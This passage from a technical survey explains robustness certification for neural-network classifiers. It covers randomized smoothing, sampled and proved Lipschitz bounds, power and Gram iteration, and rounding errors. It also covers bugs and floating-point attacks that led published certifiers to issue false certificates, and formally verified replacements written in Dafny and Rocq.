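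They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so a proof needs some simpler set of changes. One could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They add that robust networks often transfer better to new tasks and are easier to interpret, which is a reason to train such networks but does not make the ball a better description of attackers.

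The proof of the margin theorem uses only a distance and a bound on how much the margin changes per unit of that distance, so the theorem is not limited to norm balls. For rotations, the input can be the angle. Suppose a margin has been proved to change by at most 0.2 per degree, and a tester evaluates it at every whole degree from −10 to 10. Every angle in that range is within half a degree of a tested one, so if all 21 margins exceed 0.1, the answer is the same for every rotation in the range. The grid takes little computation because there is only one parameter.

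For text, researchers have measured distance by the number of single-character or single-word edits. Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds each layer with respect to such a distance and certifies a number of edits after one run of the network. A complete rewrite of a sentence that keeps its meaning still falls outside the certified radius.

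## Guarantees that do rest on sampling

Some valid guarantees depend on random samples, unlike a proved Lipschitz bound, which needs none. Each relies on a theorem that connects the samples to a claim that finitely many samples can support.

### Many draws without a violation

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from some distribution, such as the uniform distribution on an ε-ball, and none of them violates a property. If a share p of the distribution violated it, all N draws would miss the violations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This is below β whenever p exceeds ln(1/β)/N. So with confidence 1 − β,

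share of violations ≤ ln(1/β) / N.

For N = 3,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.1%. The 95% confidence level means that if testers applied the method to many classifiers that violate the property on more than 0.1% of inputs, at most 5% of those classifiers would pass.

The bound holds for any classifier in any number of dimensions, but it never reaches zero. The earlier classifier with a narrow dip in its margin gives the wrong answer on about 0.05% of its interval. About a quarter of the time, 3,000 draws would all miss this stretch. The tester would then correctly conclude that at most 0.1% of inputs are misclassified, even though the adversarial points still exist.

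*Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) states the same relation in terms of a robustness level, which measures how safe the outputs are. It shows that the level that holds with high probability is never below the worst-case level, and the two are equal when the allowed failure probability is zero. The gap can be large. In the dip example, the margin is at least 0.8 on 99.9% of the interval, but its minimum is −0.94.

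### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random draws to certify every point of a ball, and it does this by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. To certify g at x, a program takes these steps:

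1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class, A, as a guess.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it answers A.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of A. The bound holds with confidence 1 − α, and Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.
4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise report A with the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the answer A, p is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, or about 1.15 for σ = 0.5. Step 2 needs new copies because the class that won the first vote may have won partly by luck.

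If all 100,000 copies get the answer A, step 3 uses the exact form of the zero-violation bound, p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This gives a radius of about 3.81σ, the largest that 100,000 draws can certify, even if f answers A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues describe 100,000 draws as roughly enough for 4σ, but by this formula 4σ takes about 218,000 draws and 5σ takes 24 million.

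### Where the slope bound comes from

Step 4 applies the margin theorem with a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the noise. For example, let a classifier f on the real line return A for x ≥ 0 and B otherwise. After adding noise, the input is positive with probability Φ(x/σ), which is the smoothed score for A. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this score gives x/σ, which has slope 1/σ even though f jumps at 0. For positive x, the formula in step 4 then gives a radius of x, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

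No other base function can produce a steeper slope. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for every function with values between 0 and 1, including discontinuous ones. For σ = 1, the argument is:

1. Let p be the smoothed score at x. Its slope in a direction u is the average of f(x + X)·(X·u) over the noise X.
2. Among all functions whose average is p, this quantity is largest for the one that equals 1 where X·u is largest and 0 elsewhere. That function is a jump across a flat boundary, as in the example.
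3. For the jump, the slope equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). Applying Φ⁻¹ divides the slope by the same height, which leaves 1.

For general σ, the Lipschitz constant is 1/σ. The prediction can change from A to another class only if the probability of A falls to 1/2 or below. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0, the margin theorem gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The proof uses no samples. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) treats smoothing as a case of the margin theorem where the classifier's design fixes the constant. The draws estimate only the probability of A at x, whereas CLEVER uses its draws to estimate the slope itself. A probability is much easier to estimate, because changing f on a region that the noise hits once in a billion draws changes the probability by at most one billionth. The same change can raise the maximum slope of an ordinary score function without limit, which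 is why the earlier spike argument shows that sampled ratios give no guarantee but does not affect smoothing.

In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) removed the sampling for changes measured by the sum of absolute differences. For each pixel, they choose a split point uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If the split point is below 1, it divides the brightness range from 0 to 1 in two, and they replace the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Two images x and x′ can differ after this step only if a split point falls between their values at some pixel, which has probability at most ‖x − x′‖/(2λ). The smoothed scores therefore have Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ).

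This argument doesn't require the split points of different pixels to be independent, so one random number can determine all of them. For digital images and λ = 2, this leaves only 1,020 cases. A program can run f on all of them and calculate the smoothed scores exactly, so the certificate needs no confidence level.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. It gives no guarantee to someone who deploys f, which may still have adversarial points inside the certified ball. In the dip example with σ = 0.1, noise around 0 lands on the misclassified stretch about four times in 100,000. The exact probability gives a certified radius of about 0.39, so the ball contains the input 0.3, where f outputs B. At that input g outputs A, because noise around 0.3 rarely stays within such a narrow stretch.

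Nobody can calculate g exactly for a large neural network and Gaussian noise, so the deployed program estimates the vote as well. It may abstain, and it returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image but only 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 draws. With 100 draws, the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain often by moving the input to a point near the certified radius where the vote is almost tied.

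A smoothing certificate can be false with probability up to α, so Brau and colleagues put smoothing's tick for certification in brackets when they compare defences. The user chooses α, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes, and can make it much smaller with little loss of radius. With 100,000 agreeing draws, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. But α applies to each certificate separately, so at α = 0.001 the chance of at least one false certificate among 500 could be as high as 39%. The program must also draw the noise after receiving the input. If it reuses a known random seed, an attacker can search for an input on which those draws are misleading.

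The table shows the results on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 test images.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy, by Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. With only 500 images, these percentages could differ from those for the full test set by about four points. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) reports that smoothing certifies radii of up to about 3, compared with about 0.5 for Lipschitz-bounded networks. However, smoothing takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, while a Lipschitz-bounded network needs one.

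### Probabilistic Lipschitz analysis

Some guarantees leave the classifier unchanged and weaken the claim. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider settings without an attacker, where inputs come from a distribution D. They call a network probabilistically robust if

Pr(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x and x′ are independent draws from D and ε is now a probability. Among random pairs that happen to be close, all but a share ε must satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with constant k.

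The proposed method encloses all violating pairs in a set of polyhedra, then samples inside each polyhedron to estimate how probable the violations are. The final step compares this estimate with ε but includes no confidence bound, so the method as described could accept a network whose true violation probability is slightly above ε.

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, later replaced the sampling with calculation. They assume that a generative network g produces the inputs from a vector z of normally distributed numbers. Their algorithm, PROLIP, takes a box of z values and calculates:

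- a larger box that contains every input g can produce from it
- a proved upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f on that larger box
- the exact probability that two independent draws of z both land in the original box

PROLIP draws no samples and needs no local robustness test. Its theorem guarantees that, with at least the calculated probability, a random pair comes from the box and satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with the proved bound. The guarantee has no confidence level, because the only probability is the one in the claim. It applies to real inputs only to the extent that g describes them accurately.

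To prove the full property, a program would have to add up the probabilities of many boxes. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues only sketch this search and leave open how to choose the boxes. Their search stops only when the total reaches 1 − ε. PROLIP counts a pair only if both members come from the same box, so for boxes that do not overlap, the total is a sum of squared probabilities. That sum can't exceed the probability of the most probable box, so one box would have to contain almost all of the distribution and still produce only inputs within distance r of each other. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is stricter than the property requires.

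The experiments measured PROLIP's running time and did not prove the property for any network. For an MNIST classifier, the Lipschitz bound was between 10.7 and 17.5 on boxes that extended 0.00001 from their centres in each of 100 dimensions. The bound was 115.4 at both 0.001 and 0.1, because at both sizes the calculated range of g's outputs covered the classifier's whole input space. The largest of these boxes contains at most about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the distribution. For the larger of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, every bound was above 5 × 10¹⁴.

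### Probably approximately global robustness

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample whole inputs, such as images. For each input, they record the network's confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) and a robustness distance. An oracle, which can be any procedure that takes an input and returns the distance to the nearest input that the network answers differently, provides the robustness distance.

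Suppose no sampled input has confidence of at least κ and a robustness distance below ρ. Then, according to their theorem,

Pr(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min.

Here ε bounds the share of all inputs that are both confident and fragile, and p_min is a lower bound on the share that are confident. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the statement holds for every ρ at once, and for every κ up to a limit that the sample determines. A user can therefore choose ρ and κ after seeing the results.

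This freedom requires more draws. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the sample has 989,534 images, compared with about 46,000 for the zero-violation bound with one ρ and κ fixed in advance. The sample size does not depend on the size of the images or the network, because each claim concerns only two numbers per image. With p_min = 0.01, the guarantee is that fewer than 1% of sufficiently confident inputs have a distance below ρ.

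Blohm and colleagues used these settings with PGD as the oracle. They also used auto_LiRPA, a verifier that calculates sound bounds, with 31,635 images and a guarantee of 5%. They made 230 runs across 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared each run with 10,000 test images. The results agreed with the guarantee in 211 runs. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the 19 exceptions to differences between the sampled and test images. Without the two most affected groups, there were 5 exceptions in 180 runs, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the permitted δ of 1%.

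The theorem requires independent draws from the true distribution, but Blohm and colleagues drew validation images and added Gaussian noise. They prove a second theorem for this situation, in which the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ) if the probability of every event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions. With the PGD settings, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a Λ of 0.01 removes the guarantee. Noisy images are easy to distinguish from clean ones, so Λ is probably far larger than that. It would be enough for the distributions of confidence and robustness distance to be close. These could differ much less than the images do, but nobody has bounded the difference. The 211 successful runs are therefore test results, with no guarantee from the theorem for clean images.

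When the oracle is an attack such as PGD, the theorem still holds, but it applies to the distances the attack returns, which are only upper bounds on the true distances. It guarantees that PGD would find an adversarial point within ρ for fewer than 1% of confident inputs. If a network's gradients are masked, PGD can fail on all 989,534 images, and the network will appear robust even if every image has an adversarial point nearby. Testing more images doesn't correct this, because PGD can fail on them for the same reason. With auto_LiRPA, the recorded distances are lower bounds, so the guarantee does apply to the true distances.

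### Comparing the quantifiers

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) weakens the claim by requiring only that, for most inputs, violations make up at most a share t of the ball around the input. To reduce the number of simulations, it assumes that a measure of robustness is approximately normally distributed within the ball. The paper warns that the results may be inaccurate when the share of violations is extremely small, which is the case that matters most against an attacker.

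| Guarantee | What it covers near an input | Which inputs | Confidence | Can an attacker evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved Lipschitz bound | Every point of the ball | The certified input | Not needed | No |
| Gaussian smoothing | Every point of the ball, for g | The certified input | 1 − α | No, but abstention is possible |
| N clean draws from a ball | All but a small share of the ball | The tested input | 1 − β | Yes |
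| Most points, most inputs | All but a share t of the ball | Most of a distribution | Depends on the estimate | Yes |
| Probabilistic Lipschitzness, proved | Most close pairs | Pairs from a distribution | Not needed | Yes |
| Global robustness, sound oracle | Every point of the ball | Most confident inputs | 1 − δ | Yes, at the exceptions |
| Global robustness, attack as oracle | Points the attack can find | Most confident inputs | 1 − δ | Yes, with a better attack |

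A guarantee that covers most points of a ball is enough against random noise, but an attacker can search for the points it does not cover. An attacker cannot similarly exploit the error allowed by the confidence level in randomized smoothing, because that error comes from the certifier's own noise, which the attacker cannot influence if the program draws it after the attacker chooses the input.

Global robustness with a sound oracle gives an intermediate guarantee. With the auto_LiRPA settings, an attacker who receives a random confident input and may move it by less than ρ will fail at least 95% of the time, if the sample came from the right distribution. But an attacker who can choose the starting input can pick one of the exceptions. The guarantee also does not apply to an input that someone has already altered, because that input is no longer a draw from the distribution, so a high confidence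 score on it is no evidence that it is robust. A separate certificate at the altered input would still be valid, and would cover the original input if that lay within the certified radius.

### What a sampled maximum ratio would need

The sampled maximum ratio is not in the table because it is only a number calculated from the listed pairs. With a further theorem, it can support one of the weaker claims. If a tester draws N independent pairs from a distribution and the largest ratio among them is L̂, then by the argument for clean draws, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ln(1/β)/N of all pairs from that distribution have a ratio above L̂. Because the pairs must be independent, 1,000 sampled inputs provide only 500 pairs.

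*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a bound of this kind and concludes that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true Lipschitz constant with high probability. That doesn't follow, because the bound limits how many pairs exceed the estimate, not how far they exceed it. In the dip example, about 99.8% of random pairs have a ratio of at most 0.2, while the true constant is 2000.2.

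A claim about every pair of inputs needs a stronger assumption, such as the curvature limit used earlier. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) states that a guaranteed upper bound on a function's smoothness constant is intractable without further regularity assumptions. The paper approximates the constant from the available data, so its bounds on predictions depend on that approximation not being too low.

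## When the certifier itself is wrong

A proved Lipschitz bound covers input pairs that nobody sampled, but a program has to calculate it. If the program returns a bound that is too small, it issues false certificates, and its output looks normal. This has happened in published software, and one possible cause is that the certifier itself uses a sampled ratio.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

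The product bound needs the spectral norm of each weight matrix M, and many programs estimate it by power iteration. They start with a vector v, replace it with MᵀMv, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each step turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. At the end, the program reports

‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖.

Power iteration estimates the norm by measuring how much the matrix stretches a single vector v. This stretch is the ratio of output distance to input distance for the pair v and 0, so it can equal the norm but never exceed it. Power iteration picks v much better than random sampling would, but the estimate is still a lower bound, and the margin theorem needs an upper bound.

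The matrix M = diag(3, 1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 3. Starting from (1, 1), the program's estimate is 2.236 at first, 2.984 after one step and 2.9998 after two. Starting from (0, 1), every step returns (0, 1), and the estimate stays at 1 however long the program runs. A radius calculated from that estimate would be three times as large as it should be.

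A random start practically never misses the top direction completely, so slow convergence is the more realistic danger. The blog post *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) constructs a hard case, a diagonal matrix with one entry of 1 and all the others slightly smaller. In d dimensions, the gap can be chosen so that reaching a relative error of τ takes at least

(0.45/τ) · ln((d − 1)/9)

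steps. For d = 65,536, a realistic size for the early layers of an image network, this is about 4/τ. After 100 steps the estimate can therefore be 4% too low. In a network with 27 such layers the errors multiply, and the estimated product is only a third of the true one. Bringing the product within 1% takes more than 10,000 steps per layer. These counts assume one multiplication by M per step. A step with MᵀM multiplies twice, so about half as many are enough.

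The post warns that researchers who used far fewer steps may have overestimated their networks' robustness. Its experiments used the constructed matrices, so they do not show how common the problem is in trained networks. There is some reason to expect it there, though, because training pushes the estimate down and can do so without reducing the norm if the estimate misses the steepest direction.

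Power iteration can still give a guarantee, using another theorem from the post. If the starting vector has length 1 and a component of at least T in the top direction, the relative error after k steps is at most (1 + ln(1/T² − 1)) / (2k). In 65,536 dimensions, a random starting vector has a component of at least 0.0000049 with probability 99.9%. After 1,000 steps, the estimate of the squared norm is then at most 1.3% too low, so dividing it by 0.987 gives an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. The program must draw the starting vector after training, because training may have adapted the matrix to a stored vector.

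### Gram iteration approaches it from above

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that needs no starting vector. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this n times. It then calculates the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, taking its square root n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

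The Frobenius norm of diag(3, 1) is √10, or 3.162. One step produces diag(9, 1) and a bound of 3.009, and a second produces diag(81, 1) and a bound of 3.00006. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

Gram iteration loses little accuracy when a matrix stretches many directions almost equally, which is the hard case for power iteration. For a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm, and taking n square roots, one per step, reduces that factor to r^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹). With 128 units in a layer and 11 steps, the bound is at most 0.12% too high, whatever the weights are. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies two whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. A developer can therefore reasonably use power iteration throughout training and Gram iteration once at the end.

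### Three faults in a published certifier

Leino and colleagues' software trains networks that can abstain and uses power iteration to certify their answers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the software that an attacker could exploit.

One error was in the rescaling step, where the code divided each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. The addition is harmless when the length is near 1. But in a layer whose only weight was 10⁻⁵, each step multiplied the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, so the added 10⁻⁹ was ten times the length. The vector shrank instead of returning to length 1, and the code computed a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

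On a full network, the error became very large. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without robust training. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel in the product of norms, so the network's true sensitivity stayed about the same, but the certifier's estimate of it fell sharply. At a Euclidean ε of 1.58, the certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%. Attacks found adversarial points for 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.18%.

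Someone could publish such a network and advertise it as robust, and anyone who checked the claim with this certifier would conclude that it was true. Robust training that starts from weights chosen in this way does not necessarily remove the problem.

The software also mishandled ties. It adds an "abstain" class, whose score should be the highest score among the other classes after each is increased by its Lipschitz bound times ε. To exclude the top class from this comparison, the code set its entry to minus infinity, but it did the same to every class tied with it. If all the classes tie, the abstain score is also minus infinity, and the software certifies the answer at every radius, even though the input lies on the decision boundary and its true robust radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

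The remaining fault came from floating-point rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that float32 can represent at full precision, the software calculated a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified every output at every radius.

### A certifier proved in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each procedure requires and what it guarantees, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove the guarantee for all permitted inputs.

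The program first calculates a Lipschitz bound for the margin between every pair of classes, once per network. It then checks each output against the condition of the margin theorem. According to its specification, a successful check means that any network with those bounds gives the same answer throughout the ε-ball around any input where it produces those scores. A reader has to trust this specification and the definitions behind it, but not the loops that carry out the calculation.

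Every approximation in the code errs upwards. Gram iteration gives upper bounds on the norms, and where the code cuts a number to 16 decimal places, it adds back a bound on the error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. The new guess is never below √x. For x = 2 the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, all above the true value. The code calculates with exact fractions, which avoids floating-point rounding. For the network with tiny weights, its bound is 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is about 10²⁶ times too large but still a valid upper bound.

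The proof takes three facts as axioms: the norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M, the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds. These are standard theorems, but Dafny would not detect a mistake in how they were written down. The proof does not depend on Gram iteration converging, because convergence affects only how tight the bound is.

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with Leino and colleagues' method and ran both certifiers on the 10,000 test images of each data set.

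| Data set | ε | Accuracy | Certified, Dafny | Certified, older software | Time to calculate the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 hours |

On MNIST, PGD and two other attacks failed to change the answer at 97.46% of the test points, 1.72 percentage points above the certified share. Once the bounds are known, certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds.

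The older software's figures are almost the same, so its faults made little difference on networks that nobody had tampered with. Benchmarks on such networks would not have exposed those faults.

The Dafny certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add in each layer. This restriction partly explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues report a verified robust accuracy of 35.95% for their networks, and cite 78.1% at the same ε for more advanced networks with a certifier that has not been proved correct.

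### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the formula for the radius is exact, as it is for linear classifiers, because a computer may round the result up. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes an attack that moves straight towards the boundary and then tries neighbouring floating-point numbers. The attack found adversarial points inside the calculated radius for more than half of the attacked inputs on random linear classifiers, and for up to 15% on an MNIST neural network. The measured distances to these points were also subject to rounding error. When a rigorous upper bound on the distance was used instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

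The error depends on the number of features and operations, so subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius does not reliably correct for it. The paper reports successful attacks even after subtracting 0.1. It recommends interval arithmetic, in which every operation returns lower and upper bounds on the exact result.

Exact fractions also solve this problem, but only for the certifier's own calculation. Tobler and colleagues' theorem still describes a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks round at nearly every step. The real-number Lipschitz constant then no longer applies, and enlarging it slightly does not help, as we saw with the function (x + 1) − 1.

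Lipschitz bounds are usually too high, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the three networks in the table above. One search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and then narrowed down the crossing point. For each network, it collected 30 certified inputs with an adversarial point inside the certified ball. The radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When ε is this small, the certifier requires only a tiny margin, which rounding errors can exceed.

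Murray then searched around the certified test images at the usual radii, allowing only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. He found no false certificate for any of the three networks. The networks' rounding errors are very small compared with the slack in most certificates, but the certifier never checks this.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic these changes nearly cancel, but not exactly, because the bias keeps all of those units switched on. Near one million, however, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 1.52 and subtracting it again gives 1.5, and the same steps turn 1.54 into 1.5625.

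The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search can miss adversarial images, so the true numbers may be higher.

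The altered networks have biases, so they also fall outside the Dafny specification. Biases do not affect a Lipschitz bound in real arithmetic, so they do not explain the failures. The false certificates at very small radii occurred on the original networks, which have no biases.

### A separate bound on rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound for the real-number network and adds a bound on how far the rounded network can depart from it. Let L be the Lipschitz bound for a margin, E₀ a bound on that margin's rounding error at the centre x, and E₁ a bound that holds at every point of the ball. The argument has three steps:

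1. The real-number margin at x is at least the rounded margin at x minus E₀.
2. Moving from x to any x′ in the ball lowers the real-number margin by at most Lε.
3. The rounded margin at x′ is at least the real-number margin there minus E₁.

The certificate is therefore valid if

rounded margin at x > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

Suppose the margin is 1.5, L is 3 and ε is 0.4, so Lε is 1.2. If the two rounding bounds are 0.05 and 0.06, the condition holds. If both are 0.2, the condition fails and the certifier cannot certify the input, although the older check would have accepted it.

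The program finds E₀ and E₁ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number can exceed the largest value in the format. Large biases make the new errors large, and on the three altered networks Murray's certifier certified nothing at the usual radii. It also rejected every false certificate from the search at very small radii.

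The stricter condition lowers the certified share. The table shows verified robust accuracy in percent. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Data set | Real-number check | With rounding bound | With extra float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
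| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Including the rounding bound reduces verified robust accuracy by more than half on CIFAR-10, but by less than one point on EMNIST-ByClass. The difference comes from the inputs rather than the size of the network, since both networks have the same hidden layers. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass.

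The method in the last column uses measurements to recover part of the loss. Before deployment, the program runs the same network in float64, a 64-bit format with far smaller rounding errors. To get a tighter E₀, it measures how much the float32 values at x differ from the float64 ones and adds a proved bound on the float64 errors. For E₁, it measures the size of the numbers in each layer at x and adds the most they can grow within the ball. The measurements are taken only at x, but a theorem extends them to the other inputs.

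Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proved bound on its rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduces the time to calculate the norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds.

The certifier certifies nothing in float16, a 16-bit format. The bound on relative error in a sum of n products is roughly n/2048 when n/2048 is small. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, n/2048 is 1.5, so the program rejects the network.

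### What the proofs leave out

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. The proofs cover the three-step argument, the error bounds for each layer, the overflow conditions and the float64 version of Gram iteration. They assume ten standard facts about the spectral norm as axioms, along with six axioms from Rocq's own library.

The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it follows the theory. Murray checked that its real-number part exactly reproduces the Dafny certifier's output on the three image networks, and he audited the rest of the program. He used AI systems to develop the proofs and the program. Rocq can check that a proof is valid, but a person has to judge whether the theorem states the intended property, so Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements himself.

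No certifier yet combines proven code with a treatment of rounding. The Dafny project proved the code correct under the assumption that the network computes without rounding. Murray accounted for rounding but did not prove the code.

Murray's theory also assumes that the computer rounds in the standard way. TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran the networks with other software. He extended the theory to cover this behavior on paper, but not in Rocq.

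The order of operations matters too. In float64, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's real-number output and still fail to bound the output of the deployed version. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks built to exploit the difference between the two outputs. Murray's error bounds hold for any order of summation within a layer, although his Rocq proof fixes one order. The bounds do not cover specialised hardware routines that combine several operations.

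A certificate can also describe the wrong network, because verifiers usually read an exported copy. George and colleagues point out that some exporters record only the operations from one run, so the copy may lack a branch that the program takes on other inputs.

### Are certificates just more test results?

Given these failures, one could object that a certificate is only another kind of empirical evidence, showing just that nobody has found a mistake in the certifier yet. Users trusted the older software because it seemed to work, until an attack showed that it did not.

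For unproved code, the objection has some force. The false figure of 98.42% was worse evidence than an ordinary attack would have given, since an attack would have shown that the network was fragile. But the kinds of evidence still differ in what they take for granted:

| Evidence for robustness | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Radius from a sampled maximum ratio | No unsampled pair in the ball is steep enough to make the radius false |
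| Failed attack | The search would have found an adversarial point if there were one |
| Certificate from unproved code | The theorem applies, the code follows it, no norm estimate is too low, and rounding is negligible |
| Dafny certificate | The three axioms hold, Dafny and its compiler work correctly, and the network behaves as if it computed with real numbers |
| Murray's certificate | The axioms hold, Rocq works correctly, the Python program follows the theory, and the computer rounds in the standard way |

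A tester who infers safety from a failed attack assumes something close to what they are trying to show, and has to assume it again for every input and every network. A proved certifier relies on assumptions about a few axioms, programs and machines. These are the same for every input, and researchers can examine or remove them separately, as Murray did with the assumption of exact arithmetic. A mistake in one of them would still make certificates false, but researchers can look for it without searching the ball around every input.

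The guide to TorchLean expresses a verification result as a checked artifact plus named assumptions, which together imply a claim about the model. LeanDojo's *Verification* chapter in the same guide uses "proved" only for statements with a Lean theorem, "checked" for imported results that Lean has recomputed or whose structure it has validated, and "assumed" for everything else. By this standard, a report that a network is "verified" is incomplete unless it names the property and the assumptions.

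### Using attacks to test certifiers

A single adversarial point inside the certified ball refutes the certificate and shows that something in the certification process is wrong, but a failed attack does not prove the certificate correct. Anyone can check the counterexample without understanding the certifier, by running the network on the original and adversarial inputs and measuring the distance between them.

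The measurement needs care when the distance is close to the radius. Murray rechecked every pair in exact fractions and compared squared distances, which avoids rounding a square root. He also confirmed that the certifier had accepted the input and that the two float32 answers differed.

Ordinary test images are a weak test of a certifier. At the usual radii, Murray's attack found no false certificates on the unaltered networks, although his other search had shown that the certifier was unsound for float32. The failures appeared when researchers chose networks or inputs to test a particular step hard, using very small weights, equal scores or huge biases. The planted adversarial points in SoundnessBench serve the same purpose for other verifiers. Developers can rerun such cases after every code change, which would catch known faults that return but could still miss new ones.
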